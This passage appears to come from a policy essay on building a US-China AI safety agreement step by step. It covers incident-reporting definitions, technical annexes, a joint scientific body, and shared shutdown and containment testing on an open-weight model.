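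Starting with a narrow agreement makes sense because each government gives up little and can see how the other behaves. But under the Center for American Progress's proposal, a "genuine security threat" would oblige both countries to take steps to slow AI development, so each government would contest the definition's wording closely. Agreeing on what to report is easier, and negotiators could do that first.

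A narrow start can also become permanent, but a fixed date for review reduces that risk. The EU code's drafters suggested reviewing the whole safety chapter about every two years.

Technical annexes, like the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of chemicals, are another way to add detail. Experts can revise them without reopening the main text, so they suit compute thresholds and shutdown times, which go out of date quickly. They are less suitable for political choices, because a government that lost the argument over the main text may raise it again in the annex. Experts are also not neutral about numbers that determine which country's laboratories an agreement covers.

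An agreed list of examples might be the most useful next step for an incident channel. Officials from each side could take 20 invented cases, mark separately which ones they would report, and then compare answers. They would need to negotiate only the cases where they differed. The exercise could begin in a Track 2 dialogue, where no one would be bound by their answers.

To stop anyone from arguing that anything unlisted is allowed, negotiators could copy the definition of "including" from the EU code's glossary, which says the word introduces a minimum set that can be added to.

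A joint scientific body would take longest. The best precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the verification system of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. It shows that scientists from rival countries can do useful work before their governments agree. Daley thinks AI is developing too fast for such a slow process and recommends short rounds of testing, which might begin as separate national exercises.

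*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU backs an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international organisation to monitor AI safety. The United States opposes international regulation of AI, so it seems unlikely to take part for now.

The two governments may find it easier to start bilaterally. According to ChinaTechNews, Bessent said in his November speech that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Scientists in both countries could run the same shutdown and containment tests on the same open-weight model and compare their results. Since the model is already public, neither side would have to reveal one of its own. If the results differed, the governments would know that the tests were not yet reliable enough to put in an agreement.
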